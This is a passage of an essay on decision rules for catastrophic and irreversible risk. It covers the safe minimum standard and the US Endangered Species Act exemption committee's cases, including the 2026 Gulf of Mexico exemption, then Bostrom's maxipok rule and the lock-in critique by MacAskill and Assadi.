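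The method is much less extreme than minimax loss. If the chance of an outbreak in the insurance game is between 1 and 8 per cent, the worst expected loss from development is 8, which is less than the 10 that preservation costs, so the method favours development. If the chance is between 5 and 20 per cent, the worst expected loss from development rises to 20, and the method favours preservation. But the earlier problem with the two games remains. If the cure in the lottery game has the same 5 to 20 per cent chance of working, the worst expected loss is 105 for preservation and 100 for development, so the method favours development. Aversion to unknown probabilities therefore favours protection when the danger is uncertain, but counts against it when the benefit of protection is uncertain.

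Puppe and Schlag (2006) examine a different weakness of maximin, which is that it concentrates on the worst state of the world however bad that state is. Suppose a comet might destroy a valley whether or not anyone builds a dam there. The worst outcome is the same for both options, so maximin cannot choose between them. Puppe and Schlag show that Milnor's axioms lead to maximin only if the results possible in different states overlap. If everything that can happen in one state is worse than anything in the others, a planner can ignore that state without breaking the axioms. The same difficulty affects any decision about human extinction if some risk of it remains whatever people do, and Bostrom also rejects maximin for existential risk.

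### When the outcomes are unknown too

All these rules assume that someone can list the possible outcomes. Bishop and Scott think this is unrealistic for endangered species, and use "nescience" to describe a decision-maker who knows that some outcomes are missing from the list. For example, there was a time when nobody could have expected penicillin from a mould, or the cancer drug taxol from the Pacific yew.

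Nescience makes probabilities even harder to assign. The probabilities of the known outcomes should add up to one minus the probability of a surprise, but people cannot estimate the probability of something they have not thought of. Even the known outcomes are hard to value. To value a plant that may cure a cancer, an analyst would need to know when researchers will find the cure, how common the cancer will be by then, and what other treatments will exist.

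In 1991 the economist Charles Perrings proposed a method that allows for surprise. The decision-maker asks how surprising each possible loss would be, sets aside those that are not believable, and takes the largest of the rest as the "focus loss". The decision-maker then adds this to the expected value of any losses whose probabilities are known. Bishop and Scott give the example of a factory that would pollute a river. If experience with similar factories allows a good forecast of the damage to recreational fishing, the decision-maker counts that damage at its expected value. If the pollution would also wipe out a species that scientists have good reason to think holds clues to treating cancer, the decision-maker adds the full value of the treatments, with no discount for the chance that they never materialise.

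The factory goes ahead only if its benefits exceed the total. This rule is less pessimistic than minimax loss in one respect, since outlandish disasters no longer count. Bishop and Scott object that the rule still requires a value for the focus loss. They also point out that ideas of what is plausible change. A planner who knows this should make some allowance for losses that seem unbelievable today, especially if the step is irreversible.

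They do not offer a complete theory of their own. They admit that maximin isn't fully suited to nescience either, because the worst outcome anyone can imagine would dominate every decision. They turn to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people simplify and rely on rules of thumb because human minds are too limited for the problems they face. A sensible official might use markets and cost-benefit analysis for everyday business, and apply the SMS as a rule of thumb when a species is at risk.

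This defence supports the SMS as a reasonable habit for people who know little, but it does not prove that another habit would do worse. The examples of nescience are also one-sided, since the surprises are all valuable things that a preserved species might provide. A new technology could also bring surprises, some of them good.

### One rule above the line, another at it

Farmer and Randall (1998), in *The Rationality of a Safe Minimum Standard*, report critics' objection that whatever justifies using cost-benefit analysis for everyday business cannot also justify abandoning it at the edge of the critical zone. By their reasoning, the method is supposed to count every cost, including the risk of collapse. If it does, the authority can go on using it when the fish stock falls to 40,000 tonnes. If it does not, the authority should not have trusted it at 60,000 tonnes either.

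Randall had earlier compared the SMS to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast, which let him hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks. Rolfe (1994) argues that this comparison undermines the idea that the SMS is independent of cost-benefit analysis. Ulysses knew exactly what harm the Sirens would do, so tying himself up was a sensible cost-benefit decision. If people know that extinction is bad but are too short-sighted to avoid it, the SMS is likewise an application of cost-benefit analysis. If they adopt the SMS because they do not know how bad extinction would be, they should be ready to change course as they learn more, and a strictly binding rule would prevent that. In *Ulysses Revisited* (1995), he suggests that the rule may just be a signal to examine costs and benefits more closely.

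Rolfe's dilemma is a strong objection to an absolute rule. It is a weaker objection to the version with an extraordinary decision process, because that process can consider new information while making it harder to act on a weak or self-interested argument.

Farmer and Randall accept that economists had until then treated the SMS as only a change of procedure, in which they still searched for an optimum but paid some extra attention to uncertainty. They answer that a single measure of social welfare may be incomplete. People who disagree about whether consequences, rights or consent matter most can still agree to make ordinary trade-offs in ordinary cases and to set a safety limit near an irreversible loss. The switch from trade-offs to a safety limit then doesn't have to follow from the measure used for everyday decisions.

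They also use intolerable cost to decide when to act. A society that will not bear large sacrifices has to apply the standard earlier. For example, if a fishing town would refuse to close its fishery completely, the authority should start making modest cuts to the catch while the stock is still high.

Margolis and Nævdal answer the charge in the economists' own terms. In their model, a harmful stock such as pollution builds up, and there is no risk of catastrophe until it crosses a line. Beyond the line, the yearly risk rises by λ₁ for each additional unit. Keeping the stock at the line for good is the best policy if

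A ≥ ck²/2 + ckr(r + δ)/λ₁

where A is the yearly harm after a catastrophe, k the cut in emissions needed to hold the line, c a measure of how expensive cuts are, r the discount rate and δ the rate at which the pollution decays. The first term on the right is the yearly cost of holding the line. If c is 2, k is 1, and both r and δ are 5 per cent, that cost is 1. When λ₁ is 1 per cent, the yearly harm has to be at least 2 to justify stopping at the line. When λ₁ is a tenth of that, it has to be at least 11.

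Here the same objective applies on both sides of the line, and the policy changes because the danger changes, so the inconsistency disappears. A regulator does not need exact values for A and λ₁, and can use the lowest values that seem possible if they satisfy the condition. But λ₁ must be greater than zero. If the risk begins so gradually that its slope at the line is zero, the best policy is to accept some risk, however terrible the catastrophe.

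That requirement causes problems when the threshold is uncertain, which is the situation Ciriacy-Wantrup had in mind. Margolis and Nævdal suggest using its lowest possible value. But if the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, going slightly past that value is unlikely to cross it, and would cross it only slightly if it did. Average risk therefore starts with a slope near zero, and the formula allows some entry into the critical zone. Ordinary welfare economics can justify a safe minimum standard most easily where scientists can already locate a fairly sharp threshold.

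### The precautionary principle

People often confuse the safe minimum standard (SMS) with the precautionary principle, which has spread through environmental policy since the 1970s. Seidl and Tisdell treat the two as overlapping but different. Both reflect scepticism about forecasts and are meant to keep options open. But the SMS was designed for renewable resources that people might permanently destroy, while governments have invoked the precautionary principle on issues ranging from drugs to nuclear energy.

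*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* notes that no single wording of the precautionary principle has gained general agreement. The Rio version is mainly about scientific doubt, and doesn't say where to set a limit or how much cost would justify lifting it. The safe minimum standard deals with both. A government could use this standard to carry out the precautionary principle, or it could choose a tax or a period of supervised trials instead.

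Stronger versions of the principle come close to maximin. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* places it in a tradition of decision theory that follows the maxim "Live to fight another day" and puts avoiding the worst case first. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that such a principle, taken literally, forbids everything, because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. The SMS avoids this problem if its cost exception is broad enough to include dangers created by the limit itself.

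### When the risky option may also be a remedy

Sunstein accepts that maximin can make sense in some cases. In *‘We simply do not know’*, he considers regulators who can describe the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, and notes that some people see catastrophe from AI this way. He understands the temptation to eliminate the worst case, and thinks doing so makes most sense when it is fairly cheap and safe. It raises serious problems if it would impose high costs or risks, destroy large benefits, or create new dangers whose probabilities are also unknown.

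A change to the insurance game shows how much depends on that last condition. Suppose a technology is worth 10 but may cause a catastrophe with a loss of 100. If it is harmless, it will prevent a separate disaster with a loss of R. Abstaining results in a loss of 10 if the technology is dangerous and 10 + R if it is harmless. Developing it results in a loss of 100 if it is dangerous and no loss if it is harmless.

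When R is zero, this is the original insurance game and both rules recommend abstaining. Minimax regret switches to development when R exceeds 80, and minimax loss when R exceeds 90. The recommendations change because abstaining can now also lead to disaster, even though the original catastrophe is just as bad and we know no more about its probability.

If both disasters would cause a loss of 1,000, the worst loss is 1,010 for abstaining and 1,000 for developing. Minimax loss then recommends development because of the technology's everyday benefit of 10, which is far too small a reason to risk one disaster instead of the other. Minimax regret also recommends development for this reason. Neither rule can take into account which disaster is more likely, which most people would want to know.

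However, people could too easily defeat any limit by imagining a disaster that the forbidden technology might prevent. Supporters of AI development can name diseases it might cure, and opponents can name ways it might kill everyone. Someone has to judge which of these claims are believable, as in Perrings's method, and apply the same test to both sides. Under the SMS, the party that wants to cross the limit would have to provide evidence that staying inside it risks a comparable loss.

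## The cost exception in American endangered-species law

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects animals and plants that the US government lists as at risk of extinction. It originally had very few exceptions. In 1978 Congress added one that lets federal projects go ahead if their benefits are large enough. Applicants must prove their case to a committee of senior officials, which has decided only four cases, the latest in March 2026.

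### Tellico Dam and the Supreme Court

Section 7 of the Act forbids federal agencies to carry out, fund or license anything likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species or damage its critical habitat. An agency whose project might do so has to consult government biologists. If they find jeopardy, they look for a "reasonable and prudent alternative", which the Congressional Research Service's *ESA "God Squad" Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) describes as one that serves the project's purpose, is economically and technologically feasible, and avoids the jeopardy.

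The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal development agency, was already building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River when the Act became law. In August 1973 the biologist David Etnier found the snail darter, a small fish new to science, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood. Nobody knew of another population. The government listed the fish as endangered in 1975, but TVA kept building until an appeals court halted the work in January 1977, with about 10 per cent left to do. These dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)*, a 2017 history of the exemption process.

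The Supreme Court upheld that decision in *TVA v. Hill* in June 1978. The justices ruled that the wording of section 7 "admits of no exception". They accepted that the country would lose the benefits of the dam and many millions of dollars of public money, and concluded that Congress had meant to give endangered species the highest priority.

The ruling is close to a literal reading of the phrase "under all conditions". But Ciriacy-Wantrup, who wrote that phrase, had expected protection to be cheap, and in this case it meant abandoning a dam that was nine-tenths built. Congress amended the Act within five months of the ruling, the same year Bishop published his proviso about unacceptably large costs.

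### What an applicant has to prove

Only the federal agency behind a project, the governor of the state concerned, or a company that has lost a federal permit because of the Act can apply for an exemption. They must first complete the consultation with the biologists, and then have 90 days to apply.

The Secretary of the Interior (or of Commerce, for marine species) has up to 20 days to check that the applicant consulted in good faith, carried out any required biological assessment, and did not irreversibly commit resources in a way that would rule out alternatives. Congress included the last requirement because TVA had worked around the clock to finish Tellico while the project's future was still in dispute. An agency that has already spent most of the money can argue that finishing a project costs little and that stopping would waste what has been spent.

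The Act next allows 140 days for an independent administrative law judge to hold a public hearing and for the Secretary to write a report. The Endangered Species Committee then has 30 days to decide, and the whole procedure can take 280 days.

The committee has seven votes. Six officials have one each: the Secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture and the Army, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The seventh belongs to a representative of the affected state. If several states are affected, their representatives share it. The President appoints the state representatives too. Americans call the committee the "God Squad" because it can let a species die out.

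An exemption needs five votes, cast in person, and the committee must find that:

1. there is no reasonable and prudent alternative to the project;
2. the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action that would conserve the species, and it is in the public interest;
3. the project is of regional or national significance;
4. neither the agency nor the applicant has made a forbidden commitment of resources.

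The second finding sets how high the cost of protection must be before an exception may be made. A surplus of one dollar would not satisfy "clearly outweigh", but that standard is easier to meet than Bishop's "unacceptably large". The finding also compares the project with its alternatives, much as Bishop counted only the extra cost of getting oil from somewhere else as the cost of protecting the condor.

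The committee must also order measures to limit the harm, such as breeding the species in captivity or buying habitat, and the applicant pays for them for as long as the project lasts. The exemption covers only the project, and the government must still try to save the species everywhere else. Other people who use land or water may therefore face tighter restrictions.

Two members of the cabinet can override this procedure. The Secretary of State can block an exemption by certifying that it would violate a treaty. The Secretary of Defense can compel one, since the committee "shall grant" any exemption that the Secretary finds necessary for national security. The Act does not define national security or specify what the finding must contain. The President can separately exempt the rebuilding of public facilities after a disaster, but no president has done so.

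### Two dams

Congress wrote special terms for Tellico and for Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, under which each dam would automatically become exempt if the committee did not decide within 90 days. On 23 January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Its chairman, Interior Secretary Cecil Andrus, called the dam "ill-conceived and uneconomical" and regretted that people would credit the fish with stopping it. The refusal is weak evidence of how much the members would have sacrificed for the fish, because at least one of them, Andrus, thought the dam was a poor investment anyway.

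In June, Representative John Duncan of Tennessee added an exemption for Tellico to a spending bill, and the House accepted it by voice vote with little discussion. The Senate voted 53 to 45 to remove the exemption, but accepted it in September, 48 to 44. President Carter signed the bill, expressing regret about the dam, and TVA closed the gates in November.

An elected legislature arguably has a better claim than a committee of seven officials to decide which costs society should bear. But Congress had created the committee for that purpose less than a year before overruling it, and the House hardly debated the question.

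The snail darter did disappear from that part of the river. By 1984, however, biologists knew of small populations at nine places in the Tennessee River's watershed, and the government reclassified the fish from endangered to threatened. The species had survived the project expected to destroy it, and the point at which it would be lost was as uncertain as Ciriacy-Wantrup had supposed.

The Grayrocks dam threatened to reduce the flow of the Platte River in Nebraska, where endangered whooping cranes rest during migration. Nebraska, which wanted the water for irrigation, had sued along with two conservation groups. Seven weeks before the committee voted, the parties agreed to restrict the dam's use of water and set up a $7.5 million trust fund for the cranes' habitat. The committee unanimously granted the exemption, with similar measures as a condition. The Fish and Wildlife Service thought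 the settlement satisfied the Act, so the committee was hardly giving up a species because saving it cost too much.

### The spotted owl

In the third case, the Bureau of Land Management, a federal agency, planned to sell timber from old forests in Oregon. Government biologists found that 52 of the sales would jeopardise the northern spotted owl. In September 1991 the bureau applied to exempt 44 of them.

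The procedure cut the request from 44 sales to 13. When the committee met in May 1992, Interior Secretary Manuel Lujan proposed rejecting 31 sales: 11 had reasonable alternatives, 12 were in habitat set aside for the owl, and 8 were not regionally significant. The committee strengthened the measures to protect the owl, then exempted the other 13 by five votes to two, the narrowest margin that allowed an exemption. The head of the EPA and Oregon's representative voted against.

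Environmental groups then went to court, alleging that the White House had privately lobbied committee members. *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (Kranz, 2026) describes how a federal appeals court held in 1993 that such private contacts would defeat the public's right to attend the meetings and see the records, and ordered a hearing to establish what had been said. The bureau withdrew its request before the court could rule on the exemption, and later dropped the sales.

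By the end of the 1990s, the committee had granted two exemptions, but neither had let a project go ahead while the biologists still had objections.

### Why so few people applied

Three other parties applied between 1979 and 1986 but never reached a vote. One company wanted to build an oil refinery in Maine, near bald eagles and whales. Another wanted to build a barge dock in Illinois, in the habitat of an endangered mussel. An official notice reminded those involved that the applicant had the burden of proof, but the barge company sent nobody to the preliminary hearing, and the application was soon withdrawn. The third applicant, an engineer, hoped to dredge a channel used by manatees in Florida, but his client refused to support him.

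The procedure drew only six applications in almost four decades, probably more because agencies look for affordable alternatives than because five votes are hard to get. The Congressional Research Service points out that agencies usually change their projects during consultation, so most conflicts never reach the committee. It also thinks people are put off by the length of the procedure, the permanent cost of mitigation, and the embarrassment of publicly siding with extinction.

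People who bear heavy costs may also prefer to go to Congress. During a long drought in California, rules protecting the Delta smelt and several other fish limited how much water agencies could pump to farms and towns, and some users received no water from the federal project in certain years. Some campaigners called for an exemption in 2009, but neither the federal water agency nor the governor applied. In 2016 Congress passed a law that, under certain conditions, allowed more pumping than the biologists' alternatives did. As with Tellico, supporters did not have to persuade five committee members that the benefits clearly outweighed those of the alternatives.

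### The Gulf of Mexico exemption

President Trump tried to bring the committee into regular use. In January 2025 he ordered it to meet at least quarterly to consider exemptions for energy projects, and in March he gave a similar order for timber. An order in August raised the possibility of a national-security exemption for commercial space projects. But Kranz found that the committee did not meet that year because it had no applications to consider.

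The Endangered Species Committee met on 31 March 2026, 18 days after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the Interior Secretary that national security required an exemption for oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. The members voted for it unanimously, and most thought the Endangered Species Act left them no choice. The whole meeting lasted 15 minutes, according to a comment in the Yale Journal on Regulation (2026). The exemption was the third ever granted and the first for national security. *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* (Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp, 2026) called it the broadest in the law's history.

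The species most at risk is Rice's whale. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) cites an official estimate that 51 remain. In May 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that collisions with ships serving the oil industry were likely to jeopardise the whale's survival. But the service also identified an alternative that used technology to reduce collisions, and the companies had been complying with the required measures. Under the ordinary procedure, the request would probably have failed because the first required finding is that no reasonable alternative exists.

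Hegseth's main concern was a lawsuit in Maryland, where environmental groups were asking a court to strike down the 2025 opinion for underestimating the danger to wildlife. He argued that if they won, oil production might stop, which would disrupt military operations and help adversaries such as Iran and Russia. Brown (2026) reported in *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling from endangered* that the United States was at war with Iran at the time.

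This fear had some basis. The same court had struck down the previous opinion in 2024, and the industry had warned that a gap between opinions could halt or seriously slow all its operations in the Gulf. However, the court had delayed the effect of its ruling until May 2025, and the biologists finished a new opinion in time to avoid a gap. The environmental law group Earthjustice, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says that the Act had never led to the denial of an oil or gas permit in the Gulf.

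A threat to national security can be a social cost, and perhaps an intolerable one. Under the SMS, though, somebody would have to show how serious the threat was and whether a less drastic remedy existed, such as another delay by the court. The security provision requires neither, and it lets the official who wants the exemption decide that it is justified, which is almost the opposite of an extraordinary decision process.

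The government maintains that the provision also removes the need for an application, a hearing or a report. The Congressional Research Service read it differently in 2017. It expected that the committee would still have to receive the Secretary's report before voting, even though the outcome of the vote was predetermined. At the time, the Defense Department considered the exemption too slow and cumbersome for its own activities.

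The committee said it did not have to order mitigation either, but that measures named in Hegseth's findings would meet any such requirement. Some existing safeguards for wildlife remain in force. The exemption covers current leases and new ones issued through 2029, and activity under a lease may continue for 40 years. The Congressional Research Service says officials might use the same approach for fishing, water supply or oil production in other regions. A bill described in a U.S. House of Representatives report would also widen the ordinary exemption process and make more people eligible for it.

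### The lawsuits

On 18 March the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, asked a court in Washington to stop the committee from meeting, but the judge refused because the court probably lacked jurisdiction. *Another green group steps into 'God Squad' fight* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that there were five lawsuits by 14 April. The plaintiffs argue that the committee can act only when biologists have found no way to reconcile a project with a species' survival, and that a video stream alone does not count as a public meeting. Earthjustice adds that Hegseth's finding rests on what a court might do and gives no evidence of an actual conflict between oil production and wildlife protection.

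The exemption has already ended the case that prompted it. In June the Maryland court dismissed the challenge to the 2025 opinion because the exemption had left nothing for the court to decide (Noe, Petersen and colleagues, 2026, *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*).

Legal challenges to the exemption itself have so far centered on which court should hear them. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) argued that only federal appeals courts may review the committee's decisions. *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (Mike-DefendAnimals, 2026), a post on an animal-advocacy website, reports that district courts dismissed three cases in November 2026, the last of them because it belonged in an appeals court. Consolidated cases are before the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. No court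 has yet decided whether the exemption is lawful.

Judges are often reluctant to question the government's factual claims about national security. Kranz also doubts that a ruling against the committee's procedure would help the plaintiffs much. Even if the court ordered a new hearing and a full report, the committee might still have to grant the exemption as long as the Secretary of Defense stood by his finding.

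## Maxipok: maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe

The Endangered Species Act lets a committee accept an extinction if a project's benefits are large enough. Maxipok makes no such allowance. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, proposes it for anyone who acts "out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". Such a person should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In symbols, the rule selects the act

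a* = argmax_a P(no existential catastrophe | a)

where a stands for any available act, and argmax picks the one that makes the probability highest. If one policy gives humanity a 95 per cent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and another gives it 96 per cent, the rule selects the policy with 96 per cent, even if it is far more expensive and makes life much less pleasant.

### Four kinds of existential catastrophe

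The loss has to be permanent, so a plague that killed half the population would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life rather than a biological species. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* would therefore not necessarily be an existential catastrophe if people had gradually changed themselves into something else worth valuing.

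Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by how they relate to technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has close to the highest productivity and control over nature it could feasibly achieve.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches it.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches it, but in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right. An example is a rich civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience.
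- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them for good.

Researchers can describe extinction and stagnation without making an ethical judgement, but to recognise a flawed realisation they have to judge what a good future would contain. The definition also doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be bad, and Bostrom accepts that one could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

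### Why a tiny reduction in risk is worth so much

The argument for the rule assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only extinction eliminates all later generations.

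Suppose the earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. A millionth of a percentage point is 10^−8, so lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by that amount saves, in expectation,

10^−8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives

which is a hundred times a million. This is Bostrom's conservative figure. If people settle other star systems, his lower estimate is 10^34 years of life, and if most future minds run on computers it is 10^54.

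In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts the multiplication but considers it misleading. The 10^−8 has to be a reduction in cumulative risk, which is the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the next ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be no more than about two in a million. Many of the writers he discusses put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 per cent. People alive today may be able to lower the risk this century, but they have much less influence over the risk a million centuries from now.

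Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in every century and people can lower it only in the present one. If humanity survives this century, it will last four more on average, so about 5 billion lives are at stake. The same tiny reduction in risk then saves 50 lives instead of 100 million.

Thorstad makes a similar correction to a published estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological threats. One version of the estimate put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If total existential risk is 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

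The usual reply is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, which would restore most of the long future. Bostrom gives reasons to expect this after technological maturity. A disaster on one planet could not destroy colonies on many, few dangerous technologies would remain to discover, and superintelligent advisers would be better at foreseeing threats. These are guesses about a civilisation that nobody has seen, but much of the case for ignoring ordinary costs depends on them, because the price of a measure matters a great deal if it saves 50 lives in expectation.

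### Bostrom's limits on the rule

Bostrom says maxipok is at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". He grants that there are moral aims other than preventing existential catastrophe, and offers the rule mainly to help altruists prioritise their limited time and money. He leaves open how to treat infinite values and extremely small probabilities. This is a significant gap, because the argument multiplies very large numbers by very small ones. He also warns that imperfect institutions could use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or restrictions on civil liberties, and might increase existential risk as a result.

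Maxipok is restricted to impersonal concern, so it does not cover people who care mainly about those already alive. They have to balance speed against safety, because extinction would cut existing lives short, but if technology progresses slowly, people alive today might die of old age before a cure arrives. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes the abstract of a newer paper in which Bostrom adopts this standpoint, so the paper's conclusions are not applications of maxipok.

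The name resembles maximin, another term for minimax loss, but Bostrom rejects maximin for much the same reason that it fails in the case of the comet and the dam. His equivalent of the comet is a change in the physical state of empty space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach the earth at any moment. Maximin can then compare only how enjoyable each option would be for people about to die, so Bostrom concludes that it would have everyone start partying. Maxipok avoids this result because it compares the chances of extinction, which people can lower even if they cannot eliminate them.

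### How cost enters

Maxipok has no cost exception. A loss, however large, matters only if it changes the probability of existential catastrophe. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. Bostrom still puts safety before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use their resources at a steady rate for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of the total, about as much as lowering existential risk by one percentage point would gain. Bostrom concludes that a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

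Under maxipok, people would treat money and comfort in the same way. The rule would favour a safety measure that costs 3 per cent of world income and lowers existential risk from 5 to 4.9 per cent. If the resulting recession made a major war more likely and raised the total risk to 5.1 per cent, the rule would count against the measure. Bostrom expects indirect effects of this kind to be very important. He argues that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its effect on existential risk, good or bad, than through its direct benefit.

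If spending the money on pandemic prevention instead would lower the risk to 4.5 per cent, maxipok favours spending it there. Waste therefore matters only because the money could have helped prevent an existential catastrophe. Bishop's $3 million a year for the condor would count for the same reason. The ruin of a fishing village, which might be an intolerable cost under the safe minimum standard, would not count unless it affected humanity's prospects.

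### Temporary halts and permanent bans

If reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth millions of years of delay, then halting a dangerous technology for ten or even a hundred years is worth the delay, provided that the halt makes humanity safer. A permanent ban is different because it could lead to permanent stagnation.

Stagnation can result from a permanent collapse of civilisation or an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding. It can also happen without collapse, if progress levels off far below technological maturity. Bostrom's example is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, perhaps keeping power through constant surveillance and drugs that act on the brain. He considers permanent stagnation about as serious as extinction, because both would forfeit most of the value humanity could have created.

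As Bostrom describes it, a technologically mature civilisation could build superintelligent artificial minds quickly and easily if it chose to, but would not have to build them. A halt keeps this option open as long as later generations can lift it. A ban that nobody could ever lift would probably be an existential catastrophe by his definition, even if everyone lived comfortably under it.

Under maxipok, whether a halt is justified therefore depends on how likely it is to become permanent. Suppose a halt would lower the other existential risks from 10 to 6 per cent. If there is a 2 per cent chance that nobody ever lifts it, the total risk is about 8 per cent, and the halt is worthwhile. If that chance is 5 per cent, the total is nearly 11 per cent, and going ahead is safer.

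Enforcement could add to the danger. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that is easy to make, does enormous harm and has no effective defence. Preventing its use might require an authority that monitors the whole world. He warns that without adequate safeguards such an authority would itself create a very significant existential risk, including the risk of stagnation under a totalitarian regime.

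This idea of safety differs from Ciriacy-Wantrup's. A fishery is safe while its stock stays above 40,000 tonnes, and the authority can try to keep it there indefinitely. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which could last a long time on the launch pad or in space but will eventually crash if it hovers in between to save fuel. On this view, preserving the present state of technology is not enough to make it safe, and a halt is useful only if people use the time to prepare for what comes next.

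### The lock-in objection

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi criticised maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026. They object that it ignores differences between the futures in which no catastrophe occurs. Let P_x be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe after act x, and K_x the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for a baseline act that achieves nothing. The gain from x is then

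(P_x − P_b) · K_b + P_x · (K_x − K_b)

The term before the plus sign is the act's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The term after it is the trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future will be if no catastrophe occurs. Maxipok takes only existential impact into account.

Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent less valuable for as long as civilisation lasts. If the future without this government is worth 100, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5, for a net loss of 4. Maxipok still recommends the government, because a 5 per cent loss is not drastic enough to count as an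 existential catastrophe.

Conflicts like this could not arise if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible, and nobody could bring about anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom himself had written that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

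One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation might eventually discover what is best and bring it about. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments.

Another possible reason is that value has an upper limit. A peaceful, happy society of a hundred billion people might already be close to it, in which case survival would be nearly enough. But suffering does not seem to have a similar limit, so futures could vary enormously in how bad they are.

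Finally, the best uses of resources might be thousands of times better than all the others, which would make any future without them almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but argue that different groups may divide up the resources of space. If groups that put resources to the best use control 30 per cent of the galaxies, the future will have roughly 30 per cent of the value it could have had. This is probably their strongest argument, because it allows for a future of intermediate value even if their opponents are right about the best uses.

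Maxipok might also be right if the effects of everything short of an existential catastrophe fade over time. MacAskill and Assadi answer that values, institutions or the distribution of power may become permanent without any catastrophe, which they call lock-in. Advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since they can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against stored originals. The first division of space could also last if star systems prove much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill and Assadi judge, without a formal calculation, that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

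They want altruists to work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. That includes preventing extinction, but also the legal rights of digital beings and treaties that lapse unless governments renew them.

### Judging a rule of thumb

Cotton-Barratt replies on the EA Forum (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*) that a heuristic cannot be true or false. Since no heuristic always gives the right answer, he argues that people should judge maxipok by how often it guides them well compared with other rules. He would not discard it just because a better act sometimes exists, and would want practical guidance on how to find such acts. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi mostly argue against the stronger claim that nearly all impartial altruists should adopt maxipok as their guiding principle, which he does not accept either.

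He also finds a weaker version of Dichotomy more plausible. He suggests that most lock-ins that steer civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes, and following maxipok would already mean trying to avoid them. He acknowledges exceptions, such as a universe split equally between two civilisations, only one of which will use its half well.

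Cotton-Barratt is right that one counterexample does not discredit a rule of thumb. The importance of the world-government case depends on how often real decisions resemble it, and neither side has tried to count. Decisions about halting AI may resemble it more often than most, because a halt strict enough to work could need a powerful international authority. But rival governments would probably find it easier to agree on preventing extinction than on which values or institutions should last forever.

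Cotton-Barratt's earlier post *Beyond Maxipok* explains why the rule appeals to people who care about the distant future. Most effects become impossible to predict within about a thousand years, and perhaps much sooner. Extinction is an exception because it is a stable state. He thinks there may also be a good stable state, in which a society reflects and makes decisions well enough to eventually reach a great future. He would aim for this as well as for lower existential risk, but believes people know too little to commit to a particular design yet.

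A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the essay, raises a more practical problem. Nobody knows whether slowing AI development or continuing it would lower existential risk, and without that knowledge maxipok offers no guidance on AI. But MacAskill and Assadi's proposed alternative has the same problem, and it also requires estimating how good the futures in which humanity survives would be.

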